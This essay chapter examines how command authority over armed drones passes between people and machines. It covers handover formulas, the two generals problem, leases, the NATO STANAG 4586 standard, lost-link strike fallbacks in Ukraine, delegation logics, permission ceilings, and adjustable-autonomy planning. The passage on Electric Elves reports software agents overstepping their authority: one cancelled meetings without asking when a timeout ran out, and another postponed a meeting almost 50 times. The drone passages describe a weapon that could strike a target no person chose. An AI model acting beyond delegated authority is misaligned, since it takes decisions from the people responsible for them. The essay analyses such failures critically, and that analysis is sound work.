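| Never two holders | □ ¬(*G* ∧ *P*) | The commander and the pilot never hold command at the same time |
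| Never none for long | □ (¬(*G* ∨ *P*) → ◇≤5 (*G* ∨ *P*)) | If nobody holds command, somebody does within five seconds |
| No transfer without acceptance | □ (*G* → (¬*P* W *A*)) | While the commander holds command, the pilot can't get it before accepting |
| Every valid abort obeyed | □ (*V* → ◇≤2 *S*) | The attack stops within two seconds of a valid abort |

The W means "until, if ever". An ordinary "until" would require the pilot to accept eventually, which nobody can guarantee. A transfer back to the commander needs the same rule with the roles reversed.

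A system that never hands over anything satisfies the rules against two holders and against transfer without acceptance. Ensuring that a handover happens when it should is harder. *Formal Analysis of an Authority Transfer Protocol for UAVs* (Rodrigues, 2024) illustrates this with two programs that take turns using a shared resource. A model checker, software that examines every state a model can reach, confirmed that the programs never use the resource at the same time. It also produced a step-by-step counterexample to the claim that a program waiting for the resource eventually gets it. The turn passes only after a program has used the resource, so a program that never tries to use it can keep the other waiting forever. A control station that held on to an aircraft and did nothing with it would cause the same problem.

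Rodrigues applies this method to a delivery drone that flies from one ground station's area into another's. The drone can change commander only where the two areas overlap, and only after it has asked the new station to connect and the old one has sent a disconnect message. Under the initial requirements, the drone retries failed handover messages but has no deadline for completing the handover. Rodrigues also assumes some features that the protocol's designer hadn't yet implemented. This kind of check can therefore find faults in the intended design, but it can't show that a particular drone's software follows it.

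### Two generals and a lost messenger

The protocol works well if every message arrives. If messages can be lost, it runs into a well-known difficulty called the two generals problem.

Two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes an attack at dawn but doesn't want to attack without knowing that the message arrived. The other general can send a reply, but then has to worry about whether the reply arrived.

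More confirmations don't help. Suppose some plan guaranteed that both generals attack or neither does, and that they do attack if every messenger gets through. Take the plan that does this with the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so that general does the same thing either way, and the other general must match. The generals could therefore drop the last message and still have a working plan, which contradicts the choice of the plan with the fewest messages. A plan with no messages can't work either, because one general would never learn the time of the attack.

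The ground commander and the pilot have the same problem if both must be certain when command passes. The aircraft's record of who is in command helps, because it lets the aircraft accept orders from only one person at a time. But the commander and pilot may not know what the record contains. If the release reaches the aircraft and both confirmations are lost, the pilot is in command without knowing it, and the ground commander has stopped watching.

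### How the requirements conflict

Suppose the pilot has accepted the aircraft, which then loses contact with the ground commander. The aircraft cannot determine whether the commander sent a release that never arrived or is still in command and waiting for the link to return.

If the aircraft gives the pilot command after five seconds, the pilot and the commander may both hold it. This matters even if the commander's orders can't reach the aircraft, because the commander might send troops forward believing that the aircraft will hold its fire. If the aircraft waits instead, and the commander had released command, nobody holds it until the outage ends. So if an outage can last indefinitely and the aircraft has no information except the silence, no rule for the aircraft can guarantee both that two people never hold command at once and that command is never vacant for long.

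Naming a successor beforehand would shorten the wait, but it breaks the rule on acceptance if that person hasn't agreed. Even if they agreed an hour earlier, they may be landing or under attack when they have to take command.

The abort requirement fails for a simpler reason. If the link is down for more than two seconds, an abort sent at the start of the outage can't arrive in time. The aircraft could treat two seconds of silence as an abort, much as Oktenli's gate aborts when approval doesn't arrive, but then an enemy could end any attack by jamming the link. Or the designers could guarantee only that the aircraft will carry out every valid abort within two seconds of receiving it. They may be able to prove this, but it is a much weaker guarantee for a commander whose messages aren't getting through.

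The protocol could partly remedy the case of the bus by accepting an abort from either the commander or the pilot throughout a transfer, whoever holds command. Letting either of them stop an attack is usually much less dangerous than letting both give the aircraft conflicting orders. This rule suits an attacking drone better than a ship's last defence, where a mistaken abort could sink the ship.

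The requirement also depends on what counts as "valid." If an enemy can forge an abort or an acceptance that the aircraft treats as valid, the protocol can satisfy all four formulas and still produce the result the enemy wants.

### Command with an expiry time

Computer scientists often use a lease to handle lost contact. A lease is authority that ends at a set time unless it is renewed. The aircraft might grant command to the ground commander for ten seconds and renew it after every heartbeat, each time with a new expiry time. If the renewals stop arriving, the commander must stop exercising command at the last expiry time received.

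A lease expires without a message, so an enemy can't extend it by blocking communications. This relies on the assumption that the clocks roughly agree instead of on a message arriving, so it doesn't disprove the two generals argument.

Suppose the aircraft's clock and the commander's can differ by up to 0.5 seconds. When the aircraft's clock reaches the expiry time, the commander's clock may show that half a second remains. To be safe, the aircraft has to wait for the length of the lease plus the largest clock error:

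10 + 0.5 = 10.5 seconds

If the link fails just after a renewal, the sequence looks like this on the aircraft's clock:

| Time since last renewal | Ground commander | Aircraft | Pilot, who has already accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Receives a renewal, then loses the link | Stops receiving heartbeats | Waits |
| 3 s | Still holds command but can't use it | Enters "lost link" | Waits |
| 9.5–10.5 s | Stops acting as holder at some point in this interval | Keeps waiting | Waits |
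| 10.5 s | No longer holds command | Records the pilot as holder | Takes command once the confirmation arrives |

This satisfies the five-second rule because command is formally vacant for at most a second before the aircraft records the pilot as its holder. But nobody can direct the aircraft for at least 10.5 seconds, because the commander's orders aren't arriving and the aircraft doesn't yet accept the pilot's. A better requirement would count someone as holding command only if their orders can reach the aircraft. The lease would then fail a five-second limit, because it prevents two people from holding command at once by leaving a period when neither can direct the aircraft.

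If the release arrives before the link fails, the aircraft can switch to the pilot immediately. The long wait is needed only when the aircraft can't determine what the commander has done.

A two-second lease would cut the wait to 2.5 seconds, but the commander would lose command much more often. If each renewal had a one in five chance of being lost, independently of the others, the next two would both fail one time in 25, and the next ten would all fail about one time in ten million. Jamming tends to block many messages in a row, so in a war the longer lease would expire more often than this, but it would still outlast short interruptions better than the two-second lease.

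The guarantee also depends on the clocks. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite time that puts one clock off by three seconds, the aircraft may give the pilot command while the commander still holds it. The commander's console should lock its controls when the lease expires, although that can't stop someone from giving orders over another radio.

### Who decides during the gap

Nobody makes live decisions about the aircraft during the gap, when the pilot taking command has accepted it but can't yet direct it. The aircraft follows instructions that the last person to hold command stored before the link failed, so that person should remain responsible for what it does. The pilot shouldn't have to answer for a strike in those seconds.

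The gap is therefore a small case of prior judgement, even in a system designed for live override. So a force that wants someone to be able to intervene at all times should keep the stored instructions very limited. They could allow the aircraft to fly, avoid collisions and keep watching, but not to start an attack. They also need to specify whether it may finish an attack already under way.

### Handover under NATO's standard

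Armed forces already use a standard for some of this. STANAG 4586 is meant to let one control station operate different kinds of uncrewed aircraft, including those of other countries. In the third edition, NATO lets a station keep control until it disconnects, gives control up, or loses it to a station that commands an "override". The aircraft must refuse any other station that asks for control. (Here "override" means that one station displaces another, not that a person stops a machine.)

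This comes close to "never two holders", but only for each function. The standard allows one station to fly a drone while another controls its payload, which can include weapons, so two people could both correctly say they were controlling the drone. The station flying the drone can also take control of the payload by requesting it, without the other station's agreement.

The standard covers the transfer of control, which is narrower than command. A pilot might take over steering an aircraft while a ground commander keeps the authority to approve its strikes. NATO leaves the concept of operations to its members, so a force still has to write down who decides what after a handover.

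Timing is the weakest part of the standard. Its messages travel by a method that doesn't guarantee delivery, so important ones need an acknowledgement, which can also be lost, as in the two generals problem. The station must pass on an operator's command to terminate the flight within half a second, but that limit doesn't include the radio link. NATO warns designers that guaranteed delivery doesn't necessarily mean delivery by a particular time. The standard alone therefore can't ensure that an aircraft obeys an abort command within two seconds.

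The fourth edition, from 2017, improved the handover by adding a request and a reply, which the aircraft relays between the two stations. *Application of STANAG-4586 Ed. 4 based Standardization for Up-to-Dated Interoperability* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) explains that the stations previously had no direct way to exchange messages under the standard, and crews used a separate voice line to check each other's progress before, during and after a transfer.

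Kim and colleagues, who work for the South Korean arms company Hanwha Systems, argue that this makes the procedure simpler and less prone to error. That seems plausible, though they present a design rather than trial results. It would be sensible to keep a separate voice line as a backup, because it can still work when an enemy jams the aircraft's link and messages relayed through the aircraft can't get through.

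The fourth edition also has a timer that resembles a lease. If an aircraft loses its link during an important task, the timer stops any other station from taking control until a set period has passed. Kim and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that has launched a guided munition and must keep a laser pointed at the target. A new controller who moved the aircraft could send the munition somewhere else. But if the timer lasted 20 seconds and a bus stopped beside the target after five, another crew could see the bus and still be unable to take over and move the laser.

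### Handovers in flight

*Landmark Exchange of UAS Control Between Airborne Crews* (Simpson, 2023) describes a demonstration by the British defence company QinetiQ in which two airborne helicopter crews exchanged control of an uncrewed aircraft. The aircrew came from the Royal Navy's 744 Naval Air Squadron and had only a short training programme. They sent the aircraft mission instructions from ordinary commercial tablets connected to commercial radios.

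This is good evidence that a handover can work without special equipment or months of training. It gives little indication of how often handovers fail, because the account doesn't state how many were attempted and mentions no jamming or deliberate faults. QinetiQ also ran a parallel trial in simulation, which would be a cheap way to test thousands of lost and delayed messages.

### A proof for a lost wingman

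A project at the California Institute of Technology went further and used temporal logic to verify part of a real aircraft's behaviour after it lost a link. *Verification of an Autonomous Reliable Wingman using CCL* (Waydo and Klavins, 2006) describes a crewed aircraft and an autonomous one that share two data links, a fast one for each aircraft's position and movement and a slow one for commands. If the fast link fails, the autonomous aircraft can no longer stay safely in close formation, so it must move away and then try to regain contact. Pilots call this a "lost wingman" procedure.

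Waydo and Klavins wrote the protocol in a language called CCL, which describes a program as a set of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Both aircraft keep timers that show when they last sent or received data, and change mode if new data doesn't arrive in the expected time. Murray gives the main property to prove: "lost" mode leads to the distance between the aircraft always being greater than a safe separation. If *d* is the distance and *D* the safe separation, we can write it as:

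□ (lost → ◇ □ (*d* > *D*))

Whenever the aircraft is in lost mode, it eventually reaches a safe distance and stays there, presumably only until the aircraft rejoin. The formula sets no deadline, so by itself it would allow the aircraft to fly dangerously close together for some time first.

The proof also assumes that the flight controls behave as their Lyapunov certificates describe. A Lyapunov certificate identifies a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling until a controlled system settles into its intended state. If the certificate describes the real aircraft badly, for instance because a wing is damaged, the aircraft can still fly too close even when the logic is correct.

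The procedure also needs the slow link to keep working. Only one side of it ran as verified code, part of which commanded the autonomous aircraft. The human pilot followed written flight procedures and could misread or forget them.

The team tested the procedure in June 2004 with a piloted F-15 fighter and an autonomous T-33 jet. According to *UAV as a Reliable Wingman*, they cut the fast link deliberately. In Murray's record of the flight, the T-33 turned tightly away and reported the loss over the slow link, which the F-15 confirmed. When the fast link returned, the T-33 sent a request to rejoin and did so only after receiving permission.

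This shows that people can specify lost-link behaviour exactly, prove something useful about it and then use it in flight. It is much weaker evidence about weapons, because the T-33 had a safe default, moving away from the other aircraft, and didn't have to decide whether anything was a target. An enemy jammer would probably also try to block the slow link.

### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a small attack drone and its pilot. Low-flying drones can also lose their signal behind trees or buildings shortly before they strike. Both armies have responded with software that steers the drone for the last part of the flight. Once the pilot marks a target on the screen, the drone follows it without further signal.

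The military advantage seems to be large. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the rate at which drones successfully engaged their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At 15%, an army needs about seven drones per success, while at 75% it needs between one and two. These are wartime estimates, not the results of a controlled trial, and they don't measure how often a drone that missed its target hit something else.

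Ukraine's "Spider's Web" attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 used a similar fallback over a longer distance. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. Parked bombers on known airfields are close to the best case for continuing an attack without a link, because planners can choose them long beforehand and few civilians are likely to be nearby.

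Both sides use some drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot can usually abort until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but these drones weaken the argument that electronic warfare makes autonomous attack unavoidable, at least for short missions.

### Return, hold, continue or choose again

An armed drone that has lost its link could return to base, or circle and wait for contact. It could also continue to attack a target that a person has already chosen, or choose a new one. Whether this crosses the line between a human's decision and a machine's depends on where we draw it:

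| Fallback | Live-override view | Prior-judgement view | Enforced-authorisation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Hold | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Continue on the chosen target | Crosses the line | Acceptable if the strike follows soon and stays within the order | Acceptable if the permission covers a lost link and hasn't expired |
| Select a new target | Crosses the line | Crosses the line unless a person set tight limits for this situation | Crosses the line unless the permission covers new targets |

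Returning and holding carry risks even though neither starts or finishes an attack. A returning drone may lead the enemy to its launch site, and one that circles will eventually run out of power and could fall on someone. If a drone can't land safely with its warhead, the planners may need to send it to an empty area to destroy itself.

The biggest change is from continuing with a target already selected to selecting a new one, because selecting a target is a decision that a person would otherwise have made. The Pentagon drew a similar boundary in the 2012 version of its directive on autonomy in weapons. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its link, it was not allowed to select and engage targets that an operator hadn't already selected.

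I think a drone that loses its link can defensibly continue its attack when a person has recently chosen a military target and little can change before impact. A drone that loses its link 400 metres from a tank and flies at 20 metres per second will strike in 20 seconds. An order to "continue on the chosen target" would also cover a drone that loses its link 40 minutes before impact, when the person's decision is much more likely to be out of date by the time it strikes. The order should therefore limit how long the drone may continue after its last contact.

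A drone continuing an attack can also select a new target by accident. If smoke hides the tank and the software then locks on to a tractor, the drone is attacking something that no person chose, although its log may still show the original target. Designers could require the drone to break off if it loses sight of the target for more than, say, one second. This would waste some drones that would have found the right tank again, but without the rule, keeping to the human's choice of target would depend on the software never confusing two vehicles.

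## Can the content of a delegation be written down?

A handover can go smoothly and still leave the new commander unsure what the aircraft is supposed to do. A pilot who takes over a drone searching a valley, for example, needs to know what it is looking for, when it has to stop, and whether it may attack what it finds. If the drone then loses its link, its software needs the same information in a form it can follow without help.

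### A plan, a goal and some constraints

Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström (2013), in *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation*, set out a formal theory of delegation for teams of people and uncrewed aircraft. They had rescue work in mind, such as searching for survivors after a tsunami, and built a prototype that runs on their own research aircraft. They define delegation as giving one person or machine the authority and responsibility to carry out specific activities. The delegate is never a group, so it is clear who took on the job.

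They write a task as

τ = ⟨α, φ, constraints⟩

where α is a plan, φ is the goal, and the constraints are limits such as a deadline, a maximum altitude or a no-fly zone. A delegator who supplies a complete plan and strict constraints leaves the delegate little to decide. One who supplies a goal and an empty plan lets the delegate work out the method.

A delegation from *A* to *B* needs four conditions:

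| Condition | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *A* wants the goal achieved | Goal_A(φ) | An operator wants two areas scanned |
| *A* believes *B* can do the task | Bel_A Can_B(τ) | The operator has a workable proposal from an aircraft |
| *A* believes it depends on *B* for the task | Bel_A Dependent(A, B, τ) | The operator's ground station can't fly |
| *B* believes it can do the task | Bel_B Can_B(τ) | The aircraft's software has found a schedule that fits |

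For a machine, "believes" means only that its software has stored or computed the answer. If the delegate accepts, it adopts the goal and commits itself to the task, and both sides know they have an agreement. If it can't find a way to do the task within the constraints, it has to refuse.

None of the four conditions requires *A* to have the right to give the order. This omission is reasonable for a rescue team whose members cooperate as equals, but it would be a serious gap in an army. A captain may want a bridge destroyed and find a drone that can do it, but lack the authority to order the attack.

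### Two aircraft and two areas

In one of Doherty and colleagues' examples, two aircraft scan Area A and Area B at the same time, and the first aircraft then flies to a set destination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Area A is 12 square kilometres and Area B is 6. The first aircraft scans 0.4 square kilometres a minute, the second scans 0.2, and the final flight takes 15 minutes. The operator wants the scans and the flight finished within an hour.

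If scanning the areas takes *a* and *b* minutes, the mission meets the deadline when

max(*a*, *b*) + 15 ≤ 60

| Who scans what | Area A | Area B | Mission ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aircraft scans B, second scans A | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| First aircraft scans A, second scans B | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

The software might try the upper arrangement, find that it breaks the deadline, and go back to try the lower one. The operator can then accept the proposal, reject it or ask for another.

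Suppose the first aircraft is to take on the whole mission. It may pass the scan of Area B to the second aircraft unless the operator has forbidden this. But it can't accept the mission until the second aircraft has agreed to do its part. It also can't pass on the job of coordinating the mission, because it would then be an unnecessary middleman. If the second aircraft fails, the first is still responsible to the operator for both scans.

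The delegate also has some freedom once the mission starts. If a headwind slows the second aircraft to 0.1 square kilometres a minute, it will have scanned only half of Area B after 30 minutes. The first aircraft will have finished Area A by then and could help with the rest. Together they would need six more minutes, and the mission would end after 51 minutes. If the order fixed which aircraft scans which area, the first aircraft would need permission to help.

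The theory is therefore quite good at recording who agreed to do what and within which limits. Its guarantee that the plan will work holds only if the mission and the description of the aircraft cover everything that happens. For example, a scan rate measured on a calm day may be wrong in a storm.

### Mission orders with three outcomes

The US Naval Postgraduate School has worked for decades on a similar problem for naval robots. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, describe mission orders that both a commander and a machine can read. Raytheon's missile division paid for the project and employs one of the three, so their assessment isn't disinterested.

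The school's first robot submarine, Phoenix, used a rich form of logic meant to replace a submarine commander's reasoning. It worked at sea, but the researchers concluded that nobody could, in general, prove that missions written this way were correct. For its successor, Aries, they used a simpler scheme that let them check every possible outcome of a mission.

In the current version, a mission is a diagram of phases, each of which can end in success, failure or an exception. For example, a vehicle that deploys successfully goes on to the next phase, while one that fails to deploy tries to fix the problem. An exception, such as the breach of an ethical constraint, might make the vehicle wait for instructions. The team has simulated an eight-phase rescue of a sailor overboard. If no phase repeats, such a mission can unfold in at most 3⁸ = 6,561 ways, and a computer can easily check them all.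 This simple format limits an order to what can be expressed as phases, outcomes and constraints.

Software then checks the order for contradictions and missing steps. To take an invented example, it could reject an order to stay deep under water and report by radio every ten minutes, if someone had programmed it with the rule that radio needs an antenna near the surface. After that, the planners run the mission in simulation.

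Brutzman and colleagues insist that people remain accountable, so a commander must understand an order before approving it. One of their tests is whether the commander could say that a human team could carry out the same order. This seems useful because it would catch orders that are logically consistent but too complicated for anyone to follow.

### The human as a component

Orders often depend on a person acting at the right moment. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) includes that person in the model. Two staff members at NASA's Langley Research Center advised on the scenarios and the methods of checking.

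In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers describe each component by what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A tool then checks whether the combined guarantees imply that the whole team behaves as required, so nobody has to analyse the inside of every component at once.

The case study is an air taxi with a human pilot and a software copilot. The aircraft has three position sensors: GPS, lidar (which measures distances with a laser) and an inertial unit that tracks the aircraft's motion. If one sensor disagrees with the other two, the copilot tells the pilot the sensor is unreliable. The pilot agrees or disagrees, and makes the final decision.

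The tool proved nine properties of the team. For instance, if the pilot disagrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the aircraft keeps using it. If the aircraft is using an unreliable sensor, either the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier.

These proofs assume that the pilot responds to every alert one time step after it appears. One of the nine properties, that the operator responds to alerts about unreliable sensors, does little more than restate this assumption. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that a busy pilot may not answer, but they leave late and missing answers to future work. A similar proof about a Patriot crew would assume away much of what went wrong in 2003. It could guarantee that the crew's decision takes effect, but not that the crew decides correctly or in time.

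The proofs also depend on what "reliable" means. Suppose GPS and lidar are both wrong by 400 metres in the same direction, while the inertial unit is correct. Because the two wrong sensors agree, the copilot treats them as reliable and warns the pilot about the inertial unit, and all nine properties still hold.

The work was still worthwhile because it exposed nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two were in the translation of its program into a form the checker could read, and the others were in the written requirements for the copilot and the pilot. One design error was a mismatch between the verified design and the actual program. In the design, the copilot confirms that a replacement sensor is reliable before recommending it, but the program skipped this step. The team had written the design and the program in parallel. At one stage, a wrongly declared variable made the checker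 approve properties that it should have rejected.

### Authority that can only narrow

Rulers had to limit what their generals could do long before there were machines. A bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin is inscribed with one such limit. A commander had to match his half of the tally with the ruler's half before mobilising 50 or more armoured soldiers, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire.

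*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) and cites the tally as one of its precedents. AULA would supply the condition missing from Doherty and colleagues' theory, that the delegator must have authority to delegate. A register would tie each AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation. The system's orders would pair ordinary text with rules that software can test, and a checker would allow an action, deny it or refer it to a person. A military system would carry a signed copy of its orders, so the checker could work without a communications link until the orders expired.

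The main safeguard is the permission ceiling, under which nobody can delegate more authority than they hold. If *A*₁ is the set of actions open to a brigade commander, *A*₂ the set open to a company commander and *A*₃ the set open to a drone, then

*A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ *A*₃

Each set contains the next, so authority can stay the same or shrink on the way down but never grow. In an invented example, the credentials might look like this:

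| | Brigade commander | Company commander | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 km² | 20 km² inside the brigade's area | 5 km² inside the company's area |
| Period | 06:00–18:00 | 08:00–12:00 | 09:00–09:30 |
| Targets | Tanks, artillery and radars | Tanks and artillery | Tanks |
| Strikes | 10 | 4 | 1 |

If the drone finds an artillery piece, it can't attack, although the company commander could have authorised the strike. If the company commander tries to let the drone hunt until 13:00, the check fails because the company's own authority ends at noon. The check would also fail if the company commander left out a brigade ban on strikes near a hospital, because that would widen what the drone may do. If the brigade commander withdraws the company's authority at 09:10, the drone loses its authority as soon as the message reaches it. If an enemy jams the message, the drone can still strike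 until 09:30.

The ceiling alone doesn't limit the total number of strikes by several drones. If the company commander gives three drones two strikes each, every drone is below the company's limit of four, but together they could make six. Blycha and colleagues would add limits for the group. Drones that can't communicate can't keep a shared count, though, so the commander would have to divide the four strikes among them before launch.

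Another weakness is that the ceiling doesn't bind a program created outside the system, because that program has no credential. This matters more for weapons than for business software. AULA relies partly on other parties refusing to deal with such a program, as a bank might refuse an unidentified customer, but a drone doesn't need its target's cooperation. The check therefore has to be inside the weapon, and Blycha and colleagues propose a dedicated chip for this.

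A strict ceiling can also prevent a sensible exception. Under one, the evacuation vehicle that took a 7% detour despite a 5% limit would have had to wait in the woods, unless the commander had written something like the beacon-fire clause beforehand.

AULA is still mostly a design, and Blycha and colleagues are looking for governments to build it with. They acknowledge that they have yet to specify the ceiling formally, prove that it holds at every step, or set out which attacks it must resist. They are running simulations to compare the harm AI agents cause with and without AULA, but haven't reported the results.

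### Encoding an order to strike

Suppose we try to write the drone's order as a rule. The drone may strike if its position is inside the area, the time is before 09:30, and its software labels the object a tank.

The area and time limits of a delegation are easy to write down because both can be measured. Engineers can allow for ordinary measurement errors, though not for false navigation signals. If the drone's position may be wrong by up to 50 metres, the rule can stop it 50 metres short of the boundary.

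The target class is just as easy to write down but harder to apply. In the rule, "tank" means whatever the software labels a tank, and no equivalent of a 50-metre margin can allow for a tractor mislabelled as a tank.

Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, is much harder to write down. A machine can test a rule such as "do not strike if there is a civilian within 100 metres" if its sensors can detect the civilians, but that rule treats a lorry full of spare tyres the same as a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

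We could refine it by giving each target a value, say 1 for the lorry and 50 for the launcher, and allowing more expected harm for higher values. But the launcher would still score 50 after it ran out of rockets. Someone could add a rule for that case, and another for a launcher whose crew is surrendering, but the list of exceptions has no obvious end. Whoever chose the numbers would also have made the most important judgement, perhaps months earlier and without seeing the town.

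Sari's cautious rule makes a weapon disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This rule is easier to encode, but it fails if people are inside a building that the sensors can't see into. Blycha and colleagues leave proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, whose judgement software can inform but not replace.

Hostile intent concerns what someone is about to do, so a rule can only list signs of it. One of the Naval Postgraduate School's scenarios has a robot defend a merchant ship against pirates, with lethal force "if escalation of hostilities is warranted". A rule might count escalation as warranted when a boat comes within 500 metres at more than 20 knots and ignores two warnings. A fishing crew with a broken radio, racing home before a storm, could trigger this rule, while pirates who drift closer pretending to fish would not. An officer could also get both cases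 wrong, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did with an airliner, but an officer can consider evidence that the rule leaves out, such as the storm.

A commander's purpose is hard to write down for another reason. Doherty and colleagues' φ can record that both areas must be scanned, but not why. If the scan was meant to find a safe road for a convoy and the convoy is cancelled, the goal is still unmet and the aircraft will keep working towards it. The operator could add "stop if the convoy is cancelled", but would have to foresee the cancellation. Mission command leaves situations the order doesn't cover to subordinates who understand the purpose.

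An old Chinese story cited by Blycha and colleagues shows what such a subordinate can do. A general named Jin Bi commanded 100,000 troops on a border when a nobleman arrived to replace him, with a matching half of the tally as proof. Jin Bi was suspicious because it seemed wrong for someone to take over such an army with a single carriage. The tally was genuine, but it had been stolen. A machine that checked only the tally would have handed over the army. AULA would tie each credential to its registered holder, which should stop a simple theft, but it wouldn't give the machine Jin Bi's ability to sense that something was wrong.

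The best way around these difficulties may be to write down which decisions the commander keeps. An order can put strikes in consent mode in one line, without a formula for proportionality. But an army that wants the drone to strike even after losing its link has to write the proportionality judgement into the order, and so faces all the problems above.

### A valid proof of a bad order

If *E* stands for the assumptions about the world and *S* for the specification, a successful proof shows that

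*E* → *S*

for everything the modelled system can do. For the drone, *E* would include accurate navigation and correct labels, and *S* would be the rule about area, time and tanks. The proof is worth having, because it can rule out whole classes of programming error that tests might miss.

To conclude that a strike is lawful, we would also need to know that *E* is true, that the real weapon matches the model, and that every strike permitted by *S* complies with the law. The air taxi's program shows how a real system can fail to match its model. A model checker can't establish compliance with the law unless someone writes the law in logic, and we have just seen how hard that is for proportionality. For the same reason, a weapon under AULA would still need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

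The Naval Postgraduate School's hardest scenario shows how an order can pass every logical check and still be terrible. An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to give off a warship's electronic signals. If the robots are ordered to attack any source of such signals within a certain area, the order contains no contradiction, and engineers could prove that the robots will obey it. In the version where the robots react immediately, they attack a friendly or neutral ship. Brutzman and colleagues call this a war crime, although an attack made by mistake isn't always one.

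In the safer version, the order requires more deliberate steps before any counterattack. For missions of this kind, Brutzman and colleagues want a person to confirm what the ship is and authorise lethal force. The improvement therefore comes partly from better rules and partly from putting the strike in consent mode.

Simulation can show planners that an order is unwise even when it is consistent, but it exposes only the tricks that someone includes in it. The planners in this case had already thought of a decoy on a hospital ship.

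## Can a rule say when authority should change hands?

Officers mostly judge for themselves when a machine should request a decision or a person should take over. A handover protocol can specify who holds authority over a weapon, and a written order can specify what that authority covers, but neither specifies when it should change hands. Engineers have proposed rules for this that compare the expected loss from leaving control where it is with the expected loss from moving it.

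The problem is old and still open. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers on AI agents, lists among the field's current challenges how an agent should decide when to act, ask, wait, refuse or transfer control, given that the person may answer late or not at all.

### Asking, waiting and deciding alone

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has to choose which of two roads to search while a patrol waits to follow it. An officer would probably choose better than the software but may be slow to answer. The aircraft could decide alone or ask and wait. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published 2002) proposes planning a longer sequence, called a transfer-of-control strategy. The aircraft might ask the officer, gain time by telling the patrol to rest, ask again,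 and finally decide alone.

They compare strategies by expected utility:

EU = ∫ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

*P*(*t*) describes how likely a decision is to arrive at time *t*. *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has the choice at that moment, and *W*(*t*) is the cost of having waited that long. The integral adds up the results over every possible time. If the aircraft asks the officer and takes the decision back at time *T*, the formula splits into two parts:

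EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*_H(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) × [*Q*_A(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

The first part covers the case where the officer answers before *T*. The second covers the case where the officer still hasn't answered by *T*, which has probability *S*(*T*), and the aircraft makes its own, usually worse, choice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officer's choice is worth 10 and the software's is worth 6. The officer has a 50% chance of answering in each minute, and we count answers at the end of the minute. The patrol becomes more exposed as it waits, so waiting subtracts a total of 1 after one minute, 4 after two and 9 after three. Telling the patrol to rest subtracts 0.5 and sets the waiting clock back by a minute.

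| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 4 |
| Ask for one minute, then decide | 7 |
| Ask for two minutes, then decide | 6.5 |
| Ask for one minute, rest the patrol, ask for another minute, then decide | 7.25 |

Asking for one minute gives 0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 7. Resting the patrol is worth it here if it reduces the payoff by less than 1.

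The best strategy depends heavily on how the penalty for waiting grows. If each minute subtracted 1 however long the wait, waiting indefinitely would be worth 8 and would beat everything else in the table. Scerri and colleagues show that the machine should take a decision back only when the expected penalty for waiting longer exceeds the human's advantage in quality. They also find that gaining extra time helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because someone who almost never answers won't use the time and someone who answers quickly doesn't need it.

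This suits a drone circling over a road better than a ship under missile attack. The ship can't get more time to decide, and the harm from waiting rises sharply once the missile can no longer be stopped.

### Software assistants in an office

Scerri and colleagues tried the idea on their own research group at the University of Southern California. In a project called Electric Elves, each person had a software agent named Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations.

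The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask and when to act. After asking, it waited indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. This was close to veto mode, and it went badly. One Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

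The replacement planned whole strategies in advance using a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations and the chances of moving between them so that software can work out the best action in each. From June to December 2000, the replacement ran around the clock for about ten users and monitored nearly 700 meetings. The agents usually handled at least half of the delays without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the serious mistakes and that in most of the remaining errors, they asked a user a few minutes too early.

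That is decent evidence that planning ahead works better than a fixed time limit, but it didn't come from a controlled trial, and the designers were among the users. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, includes privacy and office social norms among its lessons. Some users also adapted to the rule by coming to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent classed them as late and postponed the meeting. A gun crew might adapt too, for instance by pressing a button early to stop the software from transferring a decision away from them.

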